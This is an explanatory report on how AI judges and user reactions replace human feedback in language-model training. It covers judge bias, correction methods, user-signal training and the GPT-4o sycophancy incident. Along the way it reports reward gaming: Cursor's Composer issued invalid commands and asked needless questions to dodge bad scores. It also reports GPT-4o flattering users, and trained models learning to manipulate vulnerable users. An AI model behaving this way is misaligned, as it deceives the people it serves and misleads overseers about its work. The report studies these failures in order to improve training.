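Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges in RLHF with a model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked it to explain which answer was better. They then asked for a verdict of "1" or "2" and recorded the probability the model gave to each. Because the order of the answers can sway a model, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They trained the reward model on these probabilities, as in Constitutional AI, and left the rest of RLHF unchanged.

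In statistical terms, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, using an AI judge replaces the probability that people prefer an answer with a model's estimate of that probability. Any consistent error in the estimate becomes part of what training rewards.

### Many biased labels against a few noisy ones

Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes human preference data as high in noise but low in bias. Annotators contradict each other and themselves, but much of this inconsistency averages out over many labels. An AI judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, so they don't average out.

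Suppose a company wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two correct answers. The true figure is 60%, but an AI judge that likes long answers picks the shorter one only 48% of the time. The typical error of an estimate combines the bias with the effect of chance:

typical error = √(bias² + variance of one label / number of labels)

| Labels | Average estimate | Error from chance | Typical error |
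|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from people | 60% | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 from people | 60% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 from the AI judge | 48% | 5.0 points | 13.0 points |
| 10,000 from the AI judge | 48% | 0.5 points | 12.0 points |
| 1 million from the AI judge | 48% | 0.05 points | 12.0 points |

A million AI labels give a less accurate estimate here than 17 human ones, and they would make the company very confident that people prefer longer answers. If the bias were only 2 points, the company would need about 600 human labels to match the AI judge's accuracy. AI labels are therefore a bargain when the bias is small, but the company can't measure the bias from AI labels alone.

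The example takes people's choices as the target. If most people prefer a false answer, a judge that agrees with them counts as unbiased.

### A direct comparison

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and avoiding harmful replies. The AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2 L, and the human labels came from existing datasets. For each task, the team trained copies of a much smaller model on one kind of label or the other, and people judged the results.

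| People's verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Rated its replies harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they showed no significant preference for either one's summaries or helpfulness. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

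When comparing summaries, the AI judge agreed with the human annotator 78% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time on the same dataset. This makes the AI judge look slightly better than it is, because it was tested only on comparisons where the annotator had been confident. With the best instructions, the AI judge agreed with human annotators on helpfulness 69% of the time.

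Agreement fell to 63% with the smallest judge, which was the same size as the model in training. In 68% of comparisons, evaluators still preferred the summaries of a model trained on this judge's labels to those of the starting model. A judge that is unreliable on single comparisons can still be useful for training if many of its mistakes are random, because they partly cancel out. Training worked better when the small judge replaced the reward model and scored each new answer from 1 to 10 itself. Evaluators then preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 74% of comparisons. One likely reason is that the scores no longer came from a reward model fitted to old answers.

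These were short texts that ordinary readers could assess. Lee and colleagues wrote that in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, carefully trained human experts should remain the "gold standard".

### Agreement with medical experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In those that compared AI judges with medical experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied a lot between tasks. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

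In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked 3,864 rubric items and gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95.4% of them. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer had taken the context into account, at 91% in Chinese and 94% in English. All the answers came from one model, so the judge might do worse on another model's answers. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an AI judge gave exactly the same rating as the experts about 80% of the time. The study's 6,075 pairs of ratings covered only 12 cases.

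An AI judge can agree with a human expert most of the time and still be poor at detecting mistakes. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that marks every answer as meeting it agrees with the expert 90% of the time but finds none of the faults.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two less favourable results. In one study of real cases, the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges. In another, the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The results may be mixed because it is easier to check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than to judge whether its clinical reasoning is good.

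Even 95% agreement is less reassuring in training than in testing, because over-optimisation can make a model produce more of the answers the judge gets wrong.

### Length, order and familiar style

AI judges often favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from models like themselves. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 such biases, with higher scores meaning greater susceptibility. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.0 for length and 35.2 overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 11.2 for length and 10.2 overall. Better models can evidently be much less biased, though some bias remains.

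Simple remedies for AI judges' errors include swapping the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, limiting their length and combining several judges. Combining judges helps only where they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found that only 8 of the 134 healthcare studies used calibration methods, such as swapping the order or checking whether a judge favours longer answers.

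Correcting for length is harder, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction on machine-written summaries that people had scored. People tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43 with the correction. The correction helped only where people didn't share the judge's preference for length, which a developer can't find out without asking people.

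A preference for familiar style is especially risky when the judge and the model being trained come from the same family. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with that preference would reward the trained model for habits they share and would be unlikely to mark them as faults.

### Combining human and AI labels

Adding some human labels to a large set of AI labels can leave the AI judge's bias almost unchanged. In the earlier example, combining 100 human labels with 10,000 AI labels gives an estimate of 48.1%, almost exactly the AI judge's wrong answer. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that simple mixing generally doesn't remove the bias and may reinforce it. Lee and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of label and found no improvement over human labels alone.

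Xia and colleagues use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The AI judge labels comparisons that people have already labelled, and the differences show how the judge errs. The method then subtracts that error from the training loss on the AI-labelled data. It also adjusts for the fact that the human-labelled answers came from a different model. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this worked better than simply mixing human and AI labels, and came close to training on every available clean label. In some tests, however, a model stood in for people.

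In the example, the company would find that the judge picks the shorter answer about 12 points less often than people do, and would add 12 points to the judge's 48%. But this correction is uncertain because it is estimated from only 100 comparisons. If the judge and the people agree on 78% of them, the best correction of this kind gives an estimate with a typical error of 4.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. The 10,000 AI labels then reduce the error about as much as 50 extra human labels would.

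Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that more AI labels can't get round this limit as long as the method insists on removing all the bias, unless AI and human labels match almost perfectly. They accept a little bias in return for less error from chance. With plenty of AI labels, the best share of the bias to correct is:

share = bias² / (bias² + unexplained variance / number of human labels)

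The unexplained variance is the variation in human labels that the AI labels don't predict. With 100 human labels, the company should correct about 90% of a 12-point bias but only 19% of a 2-point bias, because fully correcting the smaller bias would add more error than it removed. With 10,000 human labels, it should correct 96% of the 2-point bias.

The company doesn't know the bias in advance, so the method estimates it from human labels during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier ways of combining labels, on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their largest preference experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, so it's weak evidence about human preferences.

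People can also help the AI judge directly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verified labels with the help of outside tools and leading language models, and those labels then guided a model that labelled much more data. Labels made this way are partly human and partly AI, which makes human feedback harder to count.

### Feedback in words

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose an editor prefers one of two short stories for one of 20 equally likely reasons. Identifying that reason would take at least five well-chosen comparisons, even if every choice were perfectly reliable. The editor could instead give the reason in one written comment, such as "the last paragraph explains the joke".

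*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, from those that train the model on the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single number. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that written feedback gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert time written comments could save on work that experts can judge well, but not in the quantities that reinforcement learning requires. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. Stronger models stood in for the experts, writing detailed assessments and giving scores. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories, and Opus 4.5 judged the plans.

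They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. These gains were the target for the methods they tried next. The training for stories took roughly 150,000 expert verdicts, far too many to buy from people. They then replaced the expert with a copy of the small model as the everyday judge, and tried two ways of teaching the copy to judge like the expert.

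The cheaper way changed only the judge's instructions:

1. The expert assessed a sample of new answers.
2. A strong model used ten of these assessments to write a rubric, and repeated this to produce 10 or 20 versions.
3. The researchers tested each rubric on other answers and combined the three whose scores best matched the expert's.
4. The small model trained against the resulting judge for 50 steps.
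5. The expert checked 100 new answers. If their quality had dropped, the process started again with fresh feedback; otherwise training continued.

The other method was to fine-tune the judge to reproduce the expert's written assessments, then update it with new assessments every few hundred steps. The table shows how much of the target gain each method achieved and how many fewer expert verdicts it used than direct training.

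| How the small judge learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics based on the feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on the feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

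For research plans, the rubrics were no better than giving the small judge the expert's instructions. The rubric method used most of its expert verdicts to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, rather than to teach the judge.

The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained a story judge on scores alone, with as much data as their largest fine-tuning run used, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. In another version, the judge saw only the expert's comments, used them to write its own assessments, and trained on those. This worked as well as training on both comments and scores.

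Ye and Benton also tried asking the expert about the answers that were hardest for the small judge, or those on which the judge and the expert differed most. Neither method produced better rubrics than choosing answers at random. This casts some doubt on plans to save money by sending people only the difficult cases, though the test covered only one way of using the feedback.

The largest gap in the evidence is that language models stood in for the human experts. The small judge may learn another language model's preferences more easily than a novelist's, particularly for research plans, where both models came from Anthropic. Ye and Benton call this substitution a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice. Even with the savings, a human editor would have to write 7,500 assessments (a twentieth of 150,000), which would take nearly 1,900 hours at 15 minutes each.

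### When annotators use AI themselves

Some paid annotators may pass their work to a chatbot. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about this happening with task writing, and a retail specialist in Dzieza's article used several chatbots to write tasks. A comparison is even easier to hand over, since the annotator only has to return a choice.

This would damage the labels that developers need most. Suppose 30 of the 100 human labels in the earlier example secretly came from the AI judge. The company would then measure a bias of about 8.4 points instead of 12. Buying more labels from the same workforce wouldn't help, because the same fraction would still come from the AI judge.

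Buyers commonly check whether annotators agree with one another or with the buyer's own staff. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to assess whether annotators' choices fit the standard statistical model of preferences, and how to motivate annotators to choose carefully. Agreement checks can catch people who click at random, but they may not catch people who use AI, because in Lee and colleagues' test a model agreed with annotators about as often as annotators agreed with one another.

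Checking annotators for consistency and paying them a bonus for it could even favour those who cheat by relying on a chatbot. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o mini changed 8% of its verdicts when its answers were allowed to vary, whereas people in the small memory study changed 32% of their choices after three days.

A buyer could instead plant comparisons on which experts and AI judges are known to disagree, such as one between a long, polished answer with a serious error and a short, correct answer. The buyer could then investigate any annotator who keeps siding with the AI judges. Supervised sessions would be more reliable but cost more. Asking for written reasons is weaker protection, because a chatbot can write those too.

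### The human judgements that remained

Lee and colleagues trained on AI labels without any human comparisons, but they needed people to show that the results were as good. Medical researchers needed clinicians to find out which criteria an AI judge could apply. The methods for correcting bias needed some trustworthy human labels, and Ye and Benton's method needed thousands of expert assessments, refreshed as the model changed.

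Checking an AI judge takes far fewer human verdicts than training a model does. If the judge and people agree on about 78% of comparisons, a company needs roughly 2,100 comparisons labeled by both to measure the judge's bias to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That number is the same whether the judge then labels 10,000 answers or 10 million. With a million AI labels, the human verdicts would be about 0.2% of the total.

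The company would have to repeat the check for each criterion the AI judge might get wrong, and again when the model's answers had changed enough to make the old check unreliable. The amount of human judging therefore depends on how many kinds of work the model does and how quickly its answers change. In specialist fields the human judges must be experts, so they could account for a much larger share of the spending than of the labels.

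## Whether users of released models will supply the feedback

Users of a released model react to its answers without being paid, unlike the experts whom companies hire to judge answers. More than a billion people now use AI. If each of them sent ten messages a week and reacted to one reply in a thousand, they would produce 10 million reactions a week, about seven times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. Reactions on that scale could outnumber all the judgements of paid annotators. Whether they could replace those judgements depends on how informative each reaction is about the answer's quality.

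### What users do, and how a model can learn from it

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that only 1% to 3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate an answer, and investigates implicit signals from users as an alternative. Most other signals come from what users do after receiving an answer.

| What the user does | One way to train on it | Why it can mislead |
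|---|---|---|
| Clicks a heart or a thumb | Fit a reward model that predicts the click | People may be rating the tone |
| Accepts or ignores a suggestion | Reward acceptance and penalise rejection | People accept some bad suggestions |
| Keeps or deletes the model's edit | Reward edits that stay | Faulty code can stay unnoticed |
| Writes a follow-up message | Adjust the answer in the direction the message implies | The message may be about something else |
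| Leaves the chat | Predict whether people continue or return | They may be satisfied or may have given up |

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart. They couldn't use the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs of answers, because a heart comes without a rejected answer for comparison. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the team raised the proportion to 10% in a training set of a million replies. In a separate test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a reward model trained on single rated answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs.

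Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on predicted hearts, alongside its usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried the results on real users:

| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

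When the reward model was given the largest weight, hearts rose by 28%, mostly in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful, but because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, the model also began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

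Companies can also train models to get people to use them for longer or more often. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refined partly on real users' conversations. Seven of the eight new versions the developers tested increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The models also got much better at following instructions. But engagement is an ambiguous goal, because people may talk to a chatbot for longer when it is useful or when they are lonely.

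An accepted suggestion is better evidence of quality, since someone who accepts bad code has to fix it. Cursor uses the choices people make in its code editor to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p:

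expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion earns an average reward of 0.05 if it has a 30% chance of acceptance and −0.05 if it has a 20% chance, so the model learns to show the first kind and withhold the second. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

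### Learning from the next message

Many users who never click a feedback button do write another message, which often shows what was wrong with the last answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models on these messages without a reward model or labels. In one of its examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, then complains "I said YES or NO only" when the model replies "YES, water is wet".

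The method has three steps:

1. Calculate how probable the model considered each token of its answer when it wrote it.
2. Add the user's complaint to the prompt and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model writes no new answer.
3. Make tokens more likely if the complaint raised their probability, and less likely if it lowered it.

The size of each change depends on the logarithm of the ratio:

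advantage of a token = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 60% at first and 15% once the complaint is in the model's context. The comma's advantage is then ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 77%, its advantage is about +0.10. Training therefore discourages the extra words and keeps the answer. GRPO would give every token in the reply the same advantage.

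Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward the user has in mind. But in their derivation, an answer's average advantage equals its reward minus a term that also depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest reward need not have the highest advantage. The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than this argument.

For the main experiment, the researchers used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its makers had selected them from a larger collection, WildChat, because the users seemed to express some reaction. About 14,000 conversations included a follow-up, which gave roughly 50,000 examples. The researchers also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

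| Test (%) | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small but consistent for the selected conversations, and mostly disappeared for the random ones. A 4-billion-parameter version improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. Two versions of OLMo 3 gained less than two points on any test. Simply imitating the logged answers lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

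The method also adapted models to individual tastes, though in these tests a language model played the user and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model's summaries beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted again. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones.

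The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a leading model would gain. Unrelated follow-ups, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email, hardly changed the model. Mistaken or malicious follow-ups are a bigger problem because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't by itself distinguish them from valid corrections. People could therefore deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

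Researchers also disagree about how useful such messages are. A 2025 study found them too noisy to help much. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) attribute that finding to how the study measured improvement. They had models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

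They then looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, apparently because it favoured changes of style. An AI judge had also decided which revisions fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. Its verdicts were much more reliable on answers containing planted errors, where Gemini fixed 96% with the complaint and 86% without, and the judge preferred its correct revision only 55% of the time. Users may therefore notice faults that an AI judge would miss, though the researchers didn't train a model on the complaints.

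Some complaints express only one person's wishes. A user who asked for a pasta recipe might say afterwards that it should be vegan, but that isn't a reason to give everyone vegan pasta recipes. A model that sorted the complaints classified 48% of them as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to the agent's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It tests the new version for deterioration before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, users are nearly always judging the latest model, which reduces the risk of over-optimisation.

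In trials of Composer 1.5 with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but a company that can make one every few hours may accumulate many.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. The company argues that cheating is easier to catch with real users, because they object when their work doesn't get done. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but users are less likely to object to flattery.

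User feedback supplements Composer's other training. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments remain the main way to train such models, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to give feedback less often, but on a finished piece of work each time.

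### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

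OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data, changes to memory and other revisions. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports a test of the update without the new reward, so they don't establish how much of the increase in sycophancy that reward caused.

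OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. But none of the tests that could affect the release decision measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

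The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and to explain more fully what each update changes.

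The company said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This aim is sensible but hard to achieve. Han and colleagues at Meta found that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are.

### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* all allow training on consumers' conversations, depending on the user's settings.

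| Company | Consumer chats | Chats that a user rates or comments on | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | May use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Not by default |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | May use the feedback, and stores the whole conversation for up to five years | Only if the customer opts in or sends feedback |
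| Google | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | Other terms may apply |

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company now uses these chats unless people opt out. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

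Google also has human reviewers read some chats, assess the replies and suggest better ones. This combines users' real requests with the judgement of trained reviewers, but Google has to pay for the reviewing.

The terms set out what a company may do, but they don't reveal how much of this data ends up in training. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data by default, which matters most for professional work. Lawyers and engineers who use their employers' business accounts produce the kind of reactions that these companies now buy from experts, but the companies can't train on those reactions without permission.

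### What users can't judge

Even when developers have permission to use a user's reaction, it is only as reliable as the user's knowledge of the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with small models that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased a simulated user. A separate model read the user's reactions and decided which attempts to keep.

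In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had carried out their request. The separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it kept were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In a shopping test, where users knew what the agent had bought, a version that mistook polite disappointment for approval ruined three of five models. For two weeks, a more careful version kept four of five close to the level of models trained on the true results, but those four later declined. Larger models might be harmed less by bad examples, but they still can't learn from a user's reaction what the user didn't know.

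Expert work often resembles the customer-service test. A tenant might thank a chatbot for incorrect advice about a deposit and discover the mistake months later.

The people who respond are also unrepresentative. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those uses. A few users can also have a harmful influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

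### When user feedback would raise the share

User feedback could greatly increase the human share of the *number of signals*. The hypothetical company described earlier had 60,000 human comparisons among 6 million signals in its second year, or 1%. If it also trained on 5 million user reactions, the human share would be 46%. That figure depends on what counts as a reaction. In Meta's training set, 900,000 of the million examples were replies that nobody had given a heart, which hardly counts as a judgement. A follow-up message is human feedback in the narrow sense only when it comments on the answer.

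Human feedback's share of spending would stay the same or fall, because users are not paid. The hypothetical company spent $6 million of its $12 million budget on expert comparisons. If user reactions let it buy half as many, it would spend $3 million of a $9 million budget on them, and their share would fall from 50% to 33%.

Human feedback's share of *computing* would rise only if companies trained for longer on user reactions than on other rewards. Cursor's repeated updates show how that could happen in programming. Meta found that training a chatbot to earn heart reactions made it falsely friendly, which set a hard limit on how far the company could take that training.

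*Influence on behaviour* could rise even if user feedback made up a small part of training. GPT-4o's personality changed noticeably after OpenAI added user ratings to its existing rewards and made other changes. The influence is likely to be greatest on tone, format and matters of personal preference, which users can judge as they read. It could also be large in programming, where people soon find out whether the code works. In medicine or law, a company that wants more accurate answers would still need experts or a reliable record of what happened after the conversation.

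## What published training methods and spending show

Outsiders have to infer how much of the leading AI companies' training depends on human feedback. Some developers publish the stages in which they train a model, and leaked financial documents show what companies pay for human work and computing. The published methods suggest that human comparisons were central to training in 2023 but no longer are. Spending on human work has grown enormously since then, but spending on computing has probably grown faster.

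### Recipes from 2024 and 2025

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) says that post-training changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. In 2022 and 2023, most developers followed InstructGPT's recipe.

Meta's Llama 3, released in July 2024, still relied on people's comparisons but used them differently. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons, had the language model write several answers to every prompt, and fine-tuned the language model on the answers that scored best. Meta then applied DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best models from one round supplied answers for the next. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers, not for reinforcement learning. Annotators' choices therefore affected every round in two ways, through the reward model and through the DPO pairs.

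Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed in November 2024 with a simpler sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. GPT-4o, rather than people, made most of the preference judgments for the DPO stage. A year later, the institute used the same three stages for Olmo 3. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, it hardly used a judge and instead treated a large model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller model's answer as the rejected one. A DPO stage in a published recipe is therefore not evidence that people compared the answers.

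These open projects may not reflect how the companies with the most money train their models. Lambert and Timbers note that closed developers in 2024 used many stages of RLHF. A university or non-profit that can't afford a million comparisons has a strong reason to try AI feedback first.

In 2025, DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the main part of R1's post-training, with fine-tuning before and after it to improve the model's output. Developers then found that a single long training run covering all tasks also caused problems.

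### Specialists merged into one model

If a developer trains a model on mathematics, programming and office tasks in a single run of reinforcement learning, improvement in one field eventually makes the model worse at another. Training a separate specialist model for each field avoids this. It also lets different teams work at the same time, which matters more as post-training gets more complicated. But customers want one model, so the developer has to combine the specialists.

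The method that Lambert and Timbers see spreading in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It works like this:

1. The developer makes several copies of a model and trains each in one field, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. These are the teachers.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the fields.
3. For each answer, the teacher for that field calculates how probable it would have made each possible next token at every point.
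4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The gap that training tries to close is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of measure that RLHF uses to limit drift. At each token it is:

gap = sum over possible tokens of: student's probability × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the student is halfway through a proof and gives "so" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, while the mathematics teacher gives them 60% and 40%. The gap is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

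In ordinary distillation, the student model copies answers written by the teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher assesses each token, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which was one of the original attractions of human feedback. A 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 corrections, whereas GRPO would give the whole answer one score.

| Model | Developer and date | Specialists | How the developer combined them |
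|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | 6 | Fine-tuning on specialists' answers, then one mixed run of GRPO |
| MiMo Flash V2 | Xiaomi, January 2026 | About 6 | On-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | More than 10 | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, June 2026 | More than 10 | Two rounds of on-policy distillation, the second with refreshed teachers |
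| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, June 2026 | 3 | Fine-tuning on specialists' solutions, then a final run of reinforcement learning |

Not every developer has adopted the method. Microsoft's recipe is closer to DeepSeek-R1's, and the Chinese model GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general requests.

People may still affect such a model by writing the example answers, tasks or rubrics for a specialist, and a specialist in writing or conversation could learn from human comparisons. Lambert and Timbers list reasoning, code, mathematics and agentic work among the fields of Nemotron's teachers. They don't mention a teacher trained on human preferences, but their survey describes each recipe in a few lines and mostly names the algorithms, so the omission is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

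Distillation also makes human feedback very hard to count. Suppose a developer trains a writing specialist on 100,000 human comparisons, and a student model then writes a million answers of 1,000 tokens each across all fields, with other models correcting each token. Human comparisons are only 0.01% of the roughly one billion signals, yet the student may end up writing almost exactly as the specialist does.

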